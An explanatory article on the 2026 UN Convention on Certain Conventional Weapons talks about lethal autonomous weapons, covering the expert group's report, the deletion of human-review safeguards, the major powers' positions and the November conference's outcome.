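Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a report containing non-binding elements of a possible instrument. According to the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, they include a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

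The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said on the last day of the talks that the group understood this to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, the port gun would count as autonomous even on a day when a sailor approved every shot, because it has an automatic mode. The group also distinguished, much as the Pentagon does, between a particular formation that people have picked out and a category of targets whose members the weapon finds itself.

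Sari identifies another consequence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that the weapon needed to work. The final wording refers to a combination of weapons and components "operating together". The chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari thinks the new phrase may cover any sensor or computer that could feed information to the weapon, and that states might then have to review such equipment as part of the weapon. At the port, this could include the harbour's traffic-control radar. Reviewing the radar could prevent deaths if it tended to mislabel ferries, but a review of everything in a large military network might never end.

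Software that only recommends targets to people remains outside the rules. SIPRI made this point about the group's earlier description, citing Israel's reported systems in Gaza. The new wording still covers only systems that engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it does not seem to change this. A system like Lavender would fall outside the rules even if officers barely checked its recommendations.

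The final text is weaker than the July draft. The Washington Post reported, citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed at the end. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, puts these changes in the last 15 hours. Tan's summary lists three deletions:

- a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
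- a requirement to consider ethics when using them
- human review, before an attack, of military targets that an AI system had identified

Each country reportedly brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the American delegate's remarks in an open session that week, when he said his main concern was legal accuracy. He said anything the text presented as a legal principle had to be correct, including for states that had not joined the same treaties. That concern could explain a change of wording, but it is a weaker reason for removing reliability from a list that was never going to be binding. Tan also reports that several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's own directive.

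At the port, the deleted reliability requirement would have pushed the navy to measure how often the gun fires at civilian boats in heavy traffic, which it can do in trials with dummy ammunition. People would have had time to review decisions to fire on boats but not on missiles, so the human review clause would have needed an exception for attacks that arrive within seconds.

France's delegate said that the report also lacks limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, and asked for more work on the subject. Shortly before the report was adopted, Turkey interpreted it as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised. Suppose an officer authorises the port gun to set its own threshold to minimise expected deaths. If an attack would kill 17 sailors and a false engagement would kill three people on a boat, the formula for β gives a threshold of 15 per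 cent. The gun would then fire at boats that were up to 85 per cent likely to be civilian, which would fail even Norway's legal test. A simple safeguard would be to let the gun raise its own threshold but require a person to approve lowering it. The gun would still miss some attackers if traffic changed faster than anyone could respond.

### Where the major powers stand

Russia would give commanders the most discretion. At the September meeting, its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans and said autonomous weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war. He accepted that human control is important for obeying the law but wanted each state to choose its form. Russia could therefore approve any threshold for the port gun and claim to comply. His claim about reducing harm could in principle be true, but Russia offered no error rates to support it.

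The United States also wants to build on existing law. Its delegate praised the agreement on what the weapons are and on the role of human judgement, and asked for several more years of detailed work. He wanted the group to clarify how current rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and he proposed that states voluntarily share how they meet their obligations. A review after each modification could prevent errors, since a software update to the port gun might change how it scores ferries. Voluntary sharing could spread lessons such as those from Patriot, but neither measure would oblige a navy to choose a stricter setting.

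China has proposed banning only an extreme kind of weapon. In a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The ban would not cover the port gun, because it has an off switch. It would cover a weapon that rewrote its own threshold only if the weapon also had the other features. At the September meeting, China welcomed the experts' report and called for the next mandate to be based on consensus.

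Britain said in its 2022 policy on military AI that weapons which select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Like the American phrase, this wording allows for a system that fires at missiles automatically but needs a person's approval to fire at boats. In September Britain supported a new mandate within the CCW but did not ask for a treaty. It also stressed the need for legal, military and technical expertise.

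France and Germany favour a two-tier approach. In 2022 they joined five other European countries in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. The port gun would be regulated rather than banned because it answers to a naval commander, so preventing its errors would depend mostly on the regulations. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work with others on a mandate everyone could support. Panama cited a joint paper that Germany had submitted with Belgium, France and Singapore for the option of using Article 8, the convention's procedure for amendments and new protocols.

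### The November conference

Support for a treaty had been growing for a year. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. By August 2026, more than 70 were, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 had earlier asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, so a vote for one does not commit a government to any particular limit on its weapons.

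Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the experts' report for not fully reflecting the progress made in the talks, but calls it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements.

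The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026) describes what followed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which is openly critical of both countries. A majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the consensus rule allowed any state to block it. Over the last two days, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and then the assurance that the result would be binding. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

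The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal force open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The group could still agree on useful limits, such as the Red Cross rule on objects that are military by nature. But any state could block a limit, and the September report shows that even agreed safeguards can be removed on the last night.

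Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. South Africa, India and South Korea had warned against splitting the talks between forums, partly because the CCW includes the major military powers. Supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines left the CCW process for the same reason campaigners now want to, and the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members' navies in their own ports, but countries outside it would keep setting their own thresholds.
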